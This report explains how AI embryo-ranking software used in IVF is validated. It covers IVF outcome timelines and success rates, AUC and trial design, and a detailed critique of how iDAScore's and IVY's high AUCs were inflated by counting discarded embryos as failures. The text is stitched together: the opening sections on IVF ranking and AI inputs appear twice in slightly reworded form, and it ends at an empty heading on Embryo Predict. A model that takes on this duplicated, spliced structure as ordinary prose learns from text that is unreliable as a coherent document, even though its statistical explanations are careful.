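# AI embryo selection and the problem of validating models against slow, rare and confounded outcomes

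## How IVF embryos are ranked and when the outcome is known

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor removes eggs from a patient's ovaries, an embryologist fertilises them in a laboratory and grows the embryos for several days, and a doctor places one embryo (occasionally two) in the uterus. Clinics in the United States reported 100,158 IVF babies for 2024, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) release *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). In the United Kingdom, about one birth in 31 that year followed IVF, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the yearly statistics of the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

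One round of IVF often yields several usable embryos, but clinics mostly transfer one at a time. Embryo ranking means ordering a patient's usable embryos by their expected chance of success to decide which to transfer first. Embryologists have done this by eye for decades, and several companies now sell AI software that does it from pictures. It is hard to check how well the software works because the outcome patients want is a healthy child, which arrives about nine months later at the earliest, and only from an embryo that somebody chose to transfer.

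### From egg retrieval to a queue of embryos

A cycle usually begins with hormone drugs, which make several eggs ripen at once. Once the eggs are collected, an embryologist either mixes them with sperm or injects a single sperm into each one. The next day, the embryologist looks for two pronuclei, the separate packets of genetic material from egg and sperm, which confirm normal fertilisation. The embryo then divides into smaller and smaller cells. Many embryos stop developing early, but those that continue become blastocysts at about day 5 to 7. A blastocyst is a hollow ball of cells with a clump inside, called the inner cell mass, which can become the fetus. Its outer layer, the trophectoderm, helps form the placenta.

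The standard way to judge a blastocyst is morphology grading, in which an embryologist scores its appearance under a microscope. The widely used Gardner system gives a number for how far the blastocyst has expanded, then a letter each for the inner cell mass and the trophectoderm. A 4AB is a well-expanded blastocyst with a top-grade inner cell mass and a middling trophectoderm. The grades alone do not settle whether it should rank above a 4BA, and the letters are subjective. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* (Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026), a review from the IVI group of fertility clinics, notes that senior embryologists can rank the same set of embryos differently. Software can remove much of that disagreement, but it can also make the same ranking errors consistently.

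Some clinics also remove a few cells from each blastocyst and run a genetic test to check whether it is euploid, meaning that it has the normal number of chromosomes. The embryologist then ranks only the euploid embryos.

The doctor transfers the first-ranked embryo, and the laboratory freezes the other usable ones. Clinics favour single transfers because twins and triplets bring a higher risk of preterm birth and other complications. In 2024, single-embryo transfers made up 84% of UK transfers, according to the HFEA, and elective single-embryo transfers made up about 79% of US transfer cycles, according to ASRM. The ranking therefore sets the order in which embryos are transferred, and if the first transfer fails, the patient can come back for the second embryo. Frozen transfers account for 48% of IVF cycles in the UK. Discarding an embryo is a more final decision than ranking it low, because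 a discarded embryo can't be transferred later.

### What an AI tool takes in and gives out

Embryo-ranking software analyzes either a single still image of the blastocyst or time-lapse video. To make the video, a camera inside the incubator photographs the embryos at regular intervals, so nobody has to take them out to look at them.

With early time-lapse algorithms, an embryologist had to mark when certain events happened, such as an embryo reaching five cells, and the algorithm computed a score from those times. Newer deep-learning models process the raw video directly. Video captures events that a still image misses, such as a cell splitting abruptly into three, but it requires an expensive incubator, and a model trained on one make of incubator may do worse on another. Still images are cheaper to collect, but the result depends on when the embryologist takes the picture and how sharp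 it is.

The software usually gives each embryo a number and ranks the patient's embryos by it. The embryologist can accept or overrule the ranking.

Developers build these tools by supervised learning. They label many past embryo images by outcome ("led to a heartbeat" or "did not") and adjust the model until its scores fit the labels. These labels exist only for embryos that an embryologist chose to transfer, a problem known as selective labels. Some developers avoid waiting for the outcome by training on an earlier event, such as whether the embryo reached the blastocyst stage.

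Published accuracy figures can make a tool sound better than it is. Maresca and colleagues cite blinded tests of Life Whisperer, which uses still images to classify embryos as viable or non-viable. It correctly labelled 70.1% of the viable embryos and 60.5% of the non-viable ones, so it labelled about four in ten non-viable embryos as viable.

It is unclear how many clinics use such tools. The usual source, *Global Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Reproductive Medicine* (Shoham, Alexandroni and colleagues, 2025), reports surveys of fertility specialists from 2022 and 2025. The share of respondents who used AI rose from 24.8% to 53.2%, but only 21.6% used it regularly in 2025, and about a third of all respondents that year named embryo selection as their main application. The paper's discussion section puts 2025 adoption at 29.2%, which in the results table is the share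 who never use AI. I would not rely heavily on any of these numbers. The survey team invited 3,890 IVF units in each round and analysed 171 answers in 2025, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The wording of the question also seems to have changed between the rounds.

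## How IVF embryos are ranked and when the outcome is known

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor removes eggs from a patient's ovaries, an embryologist fertilises them in a laboratory and grows the embryos for several days, and a doctor then places one of them (occasionally two) in the uterus. Clinics in the United States reported 100,158 IVF babies for 2024, according to *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), a release from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). In the United Kingdom, about one birth in 31 that year followed IVF, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the yearly statistics from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates clinics there.

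One round of IVF treatment often yields several usable embryos. Clinics mostly transfer one at a time, so they rank each patient's embryos by expected chance of success to decide which to transfer first. Embryologists have done this by eye for decades, and several companies now sell AI software that does it from pictures. It is hard to check how well the software works because patients want a healthy child, and a clinic can find out whether an embryo leads to one only by transferring it and waiting at least about nine months.

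### From egg retrieval to a queue of embryos

A cycle usually begins with hormone drugs, which make several eggs ripen at once. After the eggs are collected, an embryologist either mixes them with sperm or injects a single sperm into each one. The next day the embryologist looks for two pronuclei, the separate packets of genetic material from egg and sperm, which confirm normal fertilisation. The embryo then divides into smaller and smaller cells. If it keeps developing, it becomes a blastocyst at about day 5 to 7. A blastocyst is a hollow ball with a clump of cells inside (the inner cell mass), which can become the fetus, and an outer layer (the trophectoderm), which helps form the placenta. Many embryos stop growing before this stage.

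The standard way to judge a blastocyst is morphology grading, in which an embryologist scores its appearance under a microscope. In the widely used Gardner system, the grade has a number for how far the blastocyst has expanded and a letter each for the inner cell mass and the trophectoderm. A 4AB is a well-expanded blastocyst with a top-grade inner cell mass and a middling trophectoderm. The grades alone do not determine whether it should rank above a 4BA, and the letters are a matter of opinion. Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, a review from the IVI group of fertility clinics, that senior embryologists can rank the same set of embryos differently. Software can remove much of that disagreement, but its rankings can still be consistently wrong.

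Some clinics add a genetic test. They remove a few cells from each blastocyst and check whether it is euploid, meaning it has the normal number of chromosomes. The embryologist then ranks the euploid embryos.

The doctor transfers the first-ranked embryo, and the laboratory freezes the other usable ones. Clinics favour single transfers because twins and triplets bring a higher risk of preterm birth and other complications. In 2024, single-embryo transfers made up 84% of UK transfers, according to the HFEA, and elective single-embryo transfers made up about 79% of US transfer cycles, according to ASRM. The ranking therefore sets the order in which embryos are transferred. If the first transfer fails, the patient can come back for the second embryo. Frozen transfers account for 48% of IVF cycles in the UK. Discarding an embryo is more final than ranking it low, because a discarded embryo can't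 be transferred later.

### What an AI tool takes in and gives out

Some ranking tools use a single still image of the blastocyst. Others use time-lapse video. A camera inside the incubator photographs the embryos at regular intervals, so nobody has to take them out to look at them.

With early time-lapse algorithms, an embryologist had to mark when certain events happened, such as an embryo reaching five cells, and the algorithm computed a score from those timings. Newer deep-learning models process the raw video without manual marking. Video captures events that a still image misses, such as a cell splitting abruptly into three, but it requires a special incubator, and a model trained on one make of incubator may do worse on another. Still images need less equipment, but the result depends on when the embryologist takes the picture and how sharp it is.

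The software usually gives each embryo a score and sorts the patient's embryos by it. The embryologist can accept the order or overrule it.

Developers build these tools by supervised learning. They collect many past embryo images, label each by whether the embryo led to a fetal heartbeat, and adjust the model until its scores fit the labels. The true label is known only for embryos that an embryologist picked for transfer, a problem known as selective labels. Some developers avoid waiting for a heartbeat by predicting an earlier event, such as whether the embryo will reach the blastocyst stage.

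Maresca and colleagues cite blinded tests of Life Whisperer, a tool that uses still images to classify embryos as viable or non-viable. It correctly labelled 70.1% of the viable embryos and 60.5% of the non-viable ones, which means it labelled about four in ten non-viable embryos as viable.

It is uncertain how many clinics use such tools. *Global Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Reproductive Medicine* (Shoham, Alexandroni and colleagues, 2025), the usual source, reports two surveys of fertility specialists. The share of respondents using AI rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025, but only 21.6% used it regularly in 2025, and about a third of all respondents named embryo selection as their main application. (The paper's discussion section gives 2025 adoption as 29.2%, which in its results is the share who never use AI.) These figures are weak evidence because the survey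 team invited 3,890 IVF units and analysed only 171 answers in 2025, and people already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

No better count seems to have appeared since. Chang's September 2026 review, *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, still relies on the same survey. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) describes AI in the laboratory as at an early stage and attributes the current advantages of AI grading purely to workflow.

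### From transfer to birth

After the transfer, news comes in stages.

| Outcome | When the clinic learns it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Blastocyst | Day 5 to 7 after fertilisation, before transfer | The embryo kept developing in the dish |
| Positive hCG test | About two weeks after transfer | The embryo has begun to implant and is producing a pregnancy hormone |
| Clinical pregnancy | About 6 to 8 weeks of pregnancy | Ultrasound shows a fetal heartbeat |
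| Ongoing pregnancy | Often about 12 weeks | The pregnancy has passed the period of highest miscarriage risk |
| Live birth | About 9 months after transfer | At least one baby is born alive |
| Child health | From birth to decades later | Whether the child is well |

Doctors count weeks of pregnancy from about two weeks before fertilisation, so a 7-week scan happens roughly a month after a blastocyst transfer. Clinical pregnancy is therefore a convenient endpoint for a trial. Definitions vary. In the Canadian register, for example, "ongoing pregnancy" means any pregnancy with a heartbeat on ultrasound.

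A pregnancy with a heartbeat can still end in miscarriage. The CDC's *2021 National ART Summary* reports 112,088 clinical pregnancies from cycles started at US clinics in 2021, of which about 82% ended in a live birth and 15.5% in miscarriage. A trial that stops at the heartbeat counts any later miscarriage as a success. This does little harm if miscarriage is equally common with both ranking methods, but the trial cannot show whether it is.

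Cumulative live birth takes even longer to measure. It means at least one live birth from all the embryos of one egg retrieval, however many transfers it takes. CDC's *Commonly Asked Questions* explains that US statisticians need 21 to 22 months of follow-up, with a year for the transfers and another 9 to 10 months for the births. Checking and publishing the data takes more time. The Canadian register has the same lag. The Canadian Fertility and Andrology Society's *2025 CARTR annual report* (2025) gives 10,532 ongoing pregnancies for 2024, but its latest births come from cycles started in 2023.

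### How often it works

The patient's age matters a great deal. These are the US figures for patients using their own eggs, for retrievals begun in 2020 and the transfers that followed within a year:

| Age | Live births per intended retrieval | Live births per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50.7% | 49.1% |
| 35–37 | 36.3% | 44.8% |
| 38–40 | 23.3% | 40.2% |
| Over 40 | 7.9% | 24.4% |

The gap between the columns in the bottom row comes from patients who never reached a transfer. In the over-40 group, 27,754 intended retrievals led to 8,973 transfers. A ranking tool can't help patients who have fewer than two usable embryos.

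Newer figures are similar. The *National Summary Report 2023* (2025) from the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), whose members include most US clinics, gives a live birth rate per intended retrieval of 53.2% for patients under 35 and 4.1% for those over 42. In the UK, HFEA's preliminary figures for 2024 show that 38% of embryos transferred to patients aged 18–34 led to a birth, compared with 8% at ages 43–44. The UK and US rates are not directly comparable, partly because HFEA excludes cycles with genetic testing, and more than half of US transfers in 2021 involved such testing.

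### Slow, rare and confounded outcomes

A *slow* outcome is known only long after the decision it should inform. Suppose a clinic transfers a patient's first-ranked blastocyst in January and it fails. The doctor transfers the second in June, and a baby is born the following February. The clinic doesn't know until then that the second-ranked embryo could become a child, and the company may have replaced the software by that time.

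A *rare* outcome happens too seldom for an ordinary study to measure. In the US data above, 0.5% of clinical pregnancies ended in stillbirth. At that rate, a trial with 400 clinical pregnancies in each group would have about two stillbirths per group. If a new ranking method doubled the risk, its group would have about four, but chance alone often produces a difference that large.

An outcome is *confounded* when it has another cause that is mixed up with the factor being tested. For example, a model might give a high score to an embryo from a 29-year-old and a low score to one from a 43-year-old, and only the first might lead to a birth. The scores may have matched the outcomes only because they followed signs of the patient's age, since older eggs more often carry chromosome errors. Scores like that wouldn't help in choosing between two embryos from the same 43-year-old.

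Even without confounding, a failed transfer is weak evidence about the embryo. The lining of the uterus may not have been ready, the doctor may have had trouble placing the catheter, or thawing may have damaged the embryo. Or the transfer may have failed by chance, since the same embryo under the same conditions would sometimes implant and sometimes not. The clinic records "no pregnancy" in every case. According to the CDC, only 40.6% of US transfers using donor eggs in 2021 led to a live birth, even though these eggs typically come from women in their 20s or early 30s without infertility. Problems with the embryo surely caused some of these failures, since young eggs carry errors too. But if others had different causes, a model with complete information about the embryo would still make wrong predictions.

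### Measuring whether a ranking works

The most common statistic in this field is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two transferred embryos that led to a heartbeat scored 8 and 6, and two that did not scored 7 and 4. The success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (8 against 7, 8 against 4, 6 against 4), so the AUC is 0.75. Those four embryos could come from four different patients, but the clinic needs to rank embryos from the same patient (within-patient ranking). Maresca and colleagues also warn that comparing AUCs across studies can be misleading when the mix of embryos or the definition of success differs.

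An AUC from old records cannot show that using the model leads to more births, so researchers test this with *randomisation*. In a trial of 800 patients, a computer might randomly assign 400 to have their embryos ranked by AI and 400 by an embryologist. The assignment ignores age, the state of the uterus and everything else, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. If a clinic instead compared this year's AI patients with last year's patients, it could mistake the effect of a new incubator for an effect of the software.

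*Intention-to-treat analysis* counts every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, even if their treatment didn't go to plan. Suppose 100 patients are assigned to the AI group, 10 never have a transfer, and 45 of the other 90 become pregnant. The pregnancy rate is 50% per patient with a transfer but 45% by intention to treat. The intention-to-treat figure is safer because patients may not drop out at random. If embryologists overruled the AI in difficult cases and researchers then excluded those patients, the trial would test the AI only on the easy cases.

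A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose 180 of 400 patients in the AI group become pregnant (45%), compared with 188 of 400 in the embryologist group (47%). The AI group's rate is 2 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 5 points higher, so the result is compatible with either a serious loss or a useful gain from using AI.

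Many trials, called *noninferiority* trials, test only whether the AI is acceptably close to the embryologist, since it might still save time. Before starting, the researchers set a noninferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will accept, say 5 points. The AI passes if no part of the confidence interval shows a larger shortfall. In the example it fails, because the interval extends to 9 points behind. With ten times as many patients and the same pregnancy rates, the interval would run from about 4 points behind to roughly level, and the AI would pass. So a failed noninferiority trial does not prove that the AI is worse, and an AI that passes may still be slightly worse than the embryologist.

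## iDAScore's training data: discarded embryos counted as failures

iDAScore is embryo-ranking software from Vitrolife, the company that makes the EmbryoScope time-lapse incubators. It analyses the incubator's video of an embryo and gives a score from 1.0 to 9.9. Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*, described how they built the first version and gave two very different test results for it. On embryos that a doctor had transferred, the AUC was 0.67. When the test also included embryos that embryologists had discarded, the AUC was 0.95. The gap arises because the team counted every discarded embryo as a failure, and discarded embryos are mostly easy to recognise.

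### How Vitrolife built the first version

The team collected videos from 18 clinics, recorded between 2011 and 2019, and labelled each embryo by what had happened to it.

| What happened to the embryo | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred, and every embryo in that transfer produced a heartbeat | 4,337 | Success |
| Transferred, no heartbeat | 10,307 | Failure |
| Discarded by an embryologist | 101,188 | Failure |
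| Still frozen | 23,002 | Left out |
| Transferred with others, and only some produced a heartbeat | 754 | Left out |

That left 115,832 embryos, of which 14,644 had known outcomes. Embryologists had discarded 1,610 of the others because a genetic test showed they were not euploid. Many of the rest had probably stopped growing. Of 5,305 test embryos with recorded times for their early divisions, only 2,046 also had one for reaching the blastocyst stage.

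The "all embryos" test includes transferred and discarded embryos but omits the 23,002 still frozen. This matters for ranking because an embryologist had judged the frozen embryos good enough to keep, so they are the main alternatives to a patient's first choice.

The model uses only the video and no information about the patient. It takes 128 frames, one per hour, starting 12 hours after the egg and sperm meet. A neural network originally designed to recognise human actions in video picks out patterns in small patches of the image over short stretches of time. A second network, designed for sequences, combines those patterns across the whole recording. The final layer outputs the heartbeat prediction, which becomes the score, and a prediction of whether the embryologist discarded the embryo. The model was therefore trained partly to imitate that decision directly.

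Successes made up less than 4% of the embryos in the training data, so the team oversampled them, drawing 50% successes, 10% transferred failures and 40% discarded embryos. Four in five of the failures the model learned from were therefore embryos that nobody had transferred.

### The test results

Berntsen and colleagues held back 15% of the data for testing, which came to 17,249 embryos, including 2,212 with known outcomes. On those 2,212, the model had an AUC of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.69), meaning it ranked a success above a failure about two times in three.

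They also tested whether the method worked at new clinics. For each of the 12 clinics with more than 250 known-outcome embryos, they trained a fresh model on the other 17 clinics and tested it on the one left out. The AUCs for known-outcome embryos ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. Two clinics with young patients had significantly low AUCs (0.60 and 0.63). They attribute this to younger patients mostly receiving top-quality blastocysts, which are hard to tell apart. That explanation is plausible, and it means the AUC depends on which embryos a clinic transfers as well as on the model.

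KIDScore D5, another, older Vitrolife product, computes a score from timings and grades that an embryologist enters by hand. On all embryos with the necessary annotations, iDAScore had an AUC of 0.92 and KIDScore 0.89, a statistically significant difference. On known-outcome embryos, the AUCs were 0.67 and 0.66, with no detectable difference. The paper concludes that iDAScore performs better, but its advantage was in recognising poor embryos. For choosing among embryos good enough to transfer, its advantage was that it needed no manual annotations.

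### Where the 0.95 comes from

An AUC compares successes with failures, one pair at a time. In the all-embryo test, the failure in each pair is either a transferred embryo or a discarded one. The overall AUC is therefore a weighted average:

AUC (all) = share of failures transferred × AUC against transferred failures + share of failures discarded × AUC against discarded embryos

In the full dataset, 10,307 of the 111,495 failures were transferred embryos (9.2%) and 101,188 were discarded (90.8%). The split was random, so the test set should have nearly the same mix. Putting in the two published AUCs gives

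0.95 = 0.092 × 0.67 + 0.908 × AUC against discarded embryos

which makes the missing figure about 0.98. The model could almost always tell an embryo that produced a heartbeat from one that an embryologist had thrown away.

Now keep that 0.98 fixed and change how well the model ranks transferred embryos:

| Ranking of transferred embryos | AUC on transferred embryos | AUC on all embryos |
|---|---|---|
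| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| iDAScore v1.0 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A model that could not choose between two transferred embryos would still score 0.93, and one that chose perfectly would score only 0.98. A score of 0.95 alone therefore does not show whether the model helps with the decision that embryologists find difficult.

Berntsen and colleagues showed the same effect by training the model on three mixes of embryos and testing each version both ways. They used cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on four-fifths of the training data and testing on the remaining fifth.

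| Training examples | AUC on transferred embryos | AUC on all embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred only, 30% successes | 0.680 | 0.903 |
| Transferred only, 50% successes | 0.686 | 0.907 |
| Transferred and discarded | 0.687 | 0.954 |

Adding discarded embryos to the training data made no significant difference to the first AUC but clearly raised the second, the AUC against discarded embryos, from about 0.93 to 0.98 by the same weighted average. Even the models trained without discarded embryos reached 0.90 overall, because most of the discarded embryos were so easy to identify.

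The last version did no worse on transferred embryos, which is a little surprising because so few of its training failures had been transferred. Perhaps the visible signs that lead an embryologist to reject an embryo are also most of what a video can show about implantation. Consistent with this, scores were higher for embryos that became blastocysts quickly and for those with better grades, and lower for embryos in which a cell had split abruptly into three.

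### IVY and the 0.93

*Deep learning as a predictive tool for fetal heart pregnancy* (Tran, Cooke and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a figure of this kind, an AUC of 0.93, for an earlier model called IVY. Tran and colleagues trained IVY on videos from eight laboratories in four countries, and the AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 when they left out each laboratory in turn. Tran co-owned Harrison AI, which had patented the method with the clinic group Virtus Health. Tran later co-wrote the iDAScore paper, and all the IVY clinics also contributed data to iDAScore.

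IVY's negative examples included transferred embryos that produced no heartbeat. They also included embryos that embryologists had discarded because fertilisation failed or was abnormal, the embryo looked grossly abnormal, or a genetic test showed that it was not euploid. The paper disclosed this in a table of labels, but its discussion presented the result as evidence that deep learning could predict whether "a transferred embryo" would implant. It also compared IVY's AUC of 0.93 with much lower AUCs from earlier studies of older algorithms. One of those studies had tested six algorithms on a single set of blastocysts, and none scored above 0.65. The comparison was unfair to the older algorithms because a set of blastocysts contains no unfertilised eggs to reject.

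Kan-Tor, Ben-Meir and Buxboim (2020) criticised the result in *Can deep learning automatically predict fetal heart pregnancy with almost perfect accuracy?*, a letter to the journal that had published it. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues set out the objection in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*: most of the embryos in the training and test data were so poor that a clinic would have discarded them anyway, which inflated the AUC. Clinics need help choosing among embryos that all look potentially viable.

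Erlich, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2022) quantified the objection in *Pseudo contrastive labeling for predicting IVF embryo developmental potential*. IVY's data contained 694 successes, 1,079 transferred failures and 7,063 discarded embryos. They argued that a model could reach 0.93 by rejecting every discarded embryo and doing little better than chance, about 55%, on the rest. The team had a commercial interest, since its affiliations included Fairtility, which sells a competing product, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Discarded embryos made up 87% of IVY's failures, so separating those perfectly and guessing among transferred embryos gives 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.93.

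The calculation does not prove that IVY was guessing. If its AUC against discarded embryos was 0.97 instead of 1, its AUC on transferred embryos would have to be about 0.67, which iDAScore later achieved, to give the same total. The 0.93 is compatible with both cases, so Erlich and colleagues went too far in treating their scenario as what the results showed. Tran and colleagues should have given a separate figure for transferred embryos. The iDAScore paper did, and it recommended that others report it alongside the overall AUC.

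The paper also presented iDAScore's AUC of 0.95 as an improvement on IVY's 0.93, but part of that improvement could come from the data alone. A model with an AUC of 0.97 against discarded embryos and 0.67 against transferred failures would have an overall AUC of 0.930 with IVY's mix of failures and 0.942 with iDAScore's. Changing the ratio of successes to failures does not in itself change an AUC, but replacing hard failures with easy ones raises it.

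### What a model learns from selective labels

Suppose an embryologist discarded a slow-growing blastocyst with a poor outer layer in 2015. The dataset labels it a failure, although nobody knows whether it could have become a child, and training pushes the model to give similar embryos low scores. The test set contains similar embryos that were also discarded and labelled as failures, so low scores for them count as correct. This does no harm if the embryologist was right, but if not, the model learns the mistake and scores better on the test because of it.

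More data may not fix wrong labels on discarded embryos, because an embryo that is never transferred can't produce the heartbeat that would show its label was wrong. More data often helps with ordinary labelling errors because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. But if embryologists in most clinics reject the same kind of embryo, adding clinics adds more examples of the same judgement.

It is unknown how many of iDAScore's discarded embryos were viable. If 1% could have led to a heartbeat, the dataset would contain about 1,000 viable embryos marked as failures, against 4,337 marked as successes. A better model that correctly scored those embryos highly would get a lower AUC on the all-embryo test than one that copied the embryologists' decisions.

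The problem can continue after a clinic adopts the software. If an embryologist discards embryos partly because of their low scores, those embryos will never have outcomes either. A company that then trains the next version on the clinic's records will have no evidence that any of those scores were wrong.

Testing only on transferred embryos avoids counting discarded embryos as failures, but every transferred embryo had already passed an embryologist's inspection. The 0.67 therefore describes performance on a narrow range of mostly good embryos, and it might be higher or lower for the borderline embryos that clinics rarely transfer. It is also pooled across patients, so detecting signs of the patient's age may have raised it.

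### The case for including discarded embryos

Counting discarded embryos as failures made sense because Vitrolife wanted software that could score every embryo in the incubator without an embryologist first removing the hopeless ones. A model trained only on transferred embryos has no examples of embryos that stopped at eight cells, so its scores for them are unpredictable. In the experiment, such models gave many discarded embryos scores that overlapped with those of transferred ones, and training on discarded embryos reduced the overlap. The label is also surely right for a large part of the 101,188 discarded embryos, since an embryo that stopped dividing on day 3 is a failure by any reasonable standard.

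Berntsen and colleagues say the all-embryo AUC is the relevant one if the software sorts every embryo, and the known-outcome AUC is the relevant one if an embryologist picks out the candidates first. The first point is fair, but embryologists already reject arrested embryos without much difficulty, so a high all-embryo AUC mainly means the tool could save them time. The patient's chance of a baby from the first transfer depends on how well the tool distinguishes among the good candidates.

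In their 2023 paper on the second version of iDAScore, *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection*, Lassen, Kragh and colleagues add that training on discarded embryos does not reduce a model's ability to separate transferred successes from transferred failures. The experiment above supports this claim, but it can't show that the practice is harmless. Any harm would fall on viable embryos that embryologists wrongly reject, and the transferred group contains none of those.

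### Siblings in the training and test sets

The first version of iDAScore had a separate flaw in its test. Berntsen and colleagues split the data at random by embryo, not by patient, so embryos from the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. The average cycle contained 5.7 embryos. For a test embryo with four siblings in the data, the chance that at least one sibling was in the training set was over 99.9%.

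*Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* (Kragh and Karstoft, 2021) warns against splitting data this way, even though Kragh also co-wrote the iDAScore paper. Siblings resemble each other in their images and outcomes, so a model may do well on a test embryo partly because it has memorised something about its siblings. The labelling rule made this resemblance stronger, because the team kept embryos from a double transfer only if both produced heartbeats or neither did, which meant the two always had the same label.

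Sibling embryos carry useful information about each other. *Using Unlabeled Information of Embryo Siblings from the Same Cohort Cycle* reports that adding data about an embryo's siblings to a prediction model corrected its classification of 62 embryos that had implanted and 15 that had not.

The flaw seems to have made little difference to iDAScore's known-outcome AUC. In the test on left-out clinics, no patient's embryos should have been in both the training and test data, and the 12 AUCs average 0.67, the same as the main result. Lassen and colleagues later split the data by treatment, which keeps all the embryos from one cycle together, and performance did not fall.

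### Version 2.0

The second version also scores embryos transferred on day 2 or 3, when there is less to see. Lassen and colleagues developed it with 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics, of which 33,687 had known outcomes. The other 147,741 had been discarded and were again labelled as failures, but during training the team showed the model equal numbers of discarded embryos and transferred embryos that failed. They used only embryos with known outcomes to match the scores to actual pregnancy rates. Among embryos grown for five days or more, the implantation rate ranged from about 6% at the lowest scores to 65% at the highest.

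For those older embryos, the AUC was 0.707 on the ones with known outcomes and 0.954 on all of them. The test set had 801 successes, 1,621 transferred failures and 17,185 discarded embryos. With that mix, a model that separated discarded embryos from successes just as well but ranked transferred embryos at random would have an AUC of about 0.94 on the full set.

On 1,175 transferred embryos with full annotations, version 2.0 scored 0.694, version 1 scored 0.672 and KIDScore D5 scored 0.645. These figures may understate the improvement over version 1, because some of these embryos had been in version 1's training data. They may also overstate the advantage over KIDScore, because some clinics had used KIDScore to choose which embryos to transfer.

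Kragh and Karstoft show why that matters by simulating two equally good models, each with an AUC of 0.76 on 1,000 embryos. They then kept only the embryos to which the first model gave more than half the maximum score, as if a clinic had used it to select embryos for transfer. On those embryos the first model's AUC fell to 0.59, because the selection had already used much of the information in its scores. The second model, whose scores were only weakly correlated with the first's, still reached 0.74. When the two sets of scores were very similar, the second model's AUC was 0.61 and its false advantage almost disappeared. The same bias affects any comparison of new software with embryologists on embryos that embryologists chose.

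Lassen and colleagues also tried to measure how well the model ranked embryos within a treatment. Among treatments that had produced at least one heartbeat, the top-scoring embryo was one that had led to a heartbeat between 83% and 86% of the time in every age group. The comparison included discarded embryos, which outnumbered transferred ones by seven to one in the test set, so it may not match the choice a clinic needs help with. If a patient had one transferred embryo and six discarded ones, the model could succeed by agreeing with the embryologist's choice.

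At one clinic that routinely ran genetic tests and transferred only euploid embryos, iDAScore version 2.0 had an AUC of 0.516 on transferred embryos, close to guessing. Its AUC for telling euploid from aneuploid embryos there was 0.68. Part of the model's performance elsewhere may come from detecting visible signs of chromosome errors, which are no longer useful once a genetic test has removed the affected embryos.

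### Validation in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly tested the existing versions on old records. Selntigia, Maresca and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models*, reviewed six retrospective studies of versions 1.0 and 2.0. Higher scores were associated with euploidy in all six, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68. Genetic results have the advantage of being available for every embryo a clinic biopsies, whether or not it is transferred. But they are only a proxy outcome, and they exist only for embryos good enough to biopsy.

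The evidence on births is weaker. In one reviewed study, Cimadomo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.66 for live birth after transfers of single euploid embryos, about as good as embryologists' assessments. That conflicts with the near-chance result from the euploid-only clinic, and one clinic is too little evidence to settle the question. In another, Bori and colleagues found that embryos that miscarried averaged a score of 6.6, compared with 6.9 for those that led to a live birth. Scores within each group varied by more than 2 points either way, so that difference would rarely help anyone choose between embryos. Selntigia and colleagues also point out that Vitrolife has not fully disclosed what its training data contains, so outsiders can't check it for bias.

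*Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model* (2025) tested iDAScore at a clinic that had supplied none of the training data. Scores there correlated with clinical pregnancy, miscarriage and live birth. Babies' health at birth did not differ significantly between score groups, although the proportion of boys did. This is useful evidence that the score carries over to a new clinic and to an outcome later than a fetal heartbeat, but it covers only embryos that someone chose to transfer.

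Some newer work on other models leaves out discarded embryos. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (2026) compared a model with a group of embryologists at picking which of two blastocyst images showed the embryo that had led to a pregnancy. Guessing gives 50%, and there are no easy rejections to raise the score. The model did significantly better than the embryologists. But the selection bias in Kragh and Karstoft's simulation applies here too if embryologists had originally chosen these embryos by the same features they used in the test.

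The IVY result is still cited without the qualification it needs. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, a review published in June, cites the model as an illustration that deep networks can find predictive features that embryologists do not consciously record. The model's AUC is poor evidence for that, because it came mostly from separating successes from embryos that embryologists had already rejected. Kragh and Karstoft concluded in 2021 that only randomised trials could properly compare such a model with current practice. A trial of iDAScore version 1 was under way when Lassen and colleagues published version 2.0.

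## Embryo Predict before its trial: telling patients apart versus ranking one patient's embryos

Embryo Predict is ranking software from Alife Health, a US company. It scores a single still picture of each blastocyst taken through an ordinary laboratory microscope, so a clinic needs no time-lapse incubator. Before LOTUS, the software's randomised trial, Alife had evidence from two studies of past transfers, both of which pooled embryos from many patients. A model can do well on pooled embryos by detecting signs of the patient's age, the clinic or the equipment, none of which helps to choose between two embryos from the same patient.

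### Microscopes, pipettes and clinics

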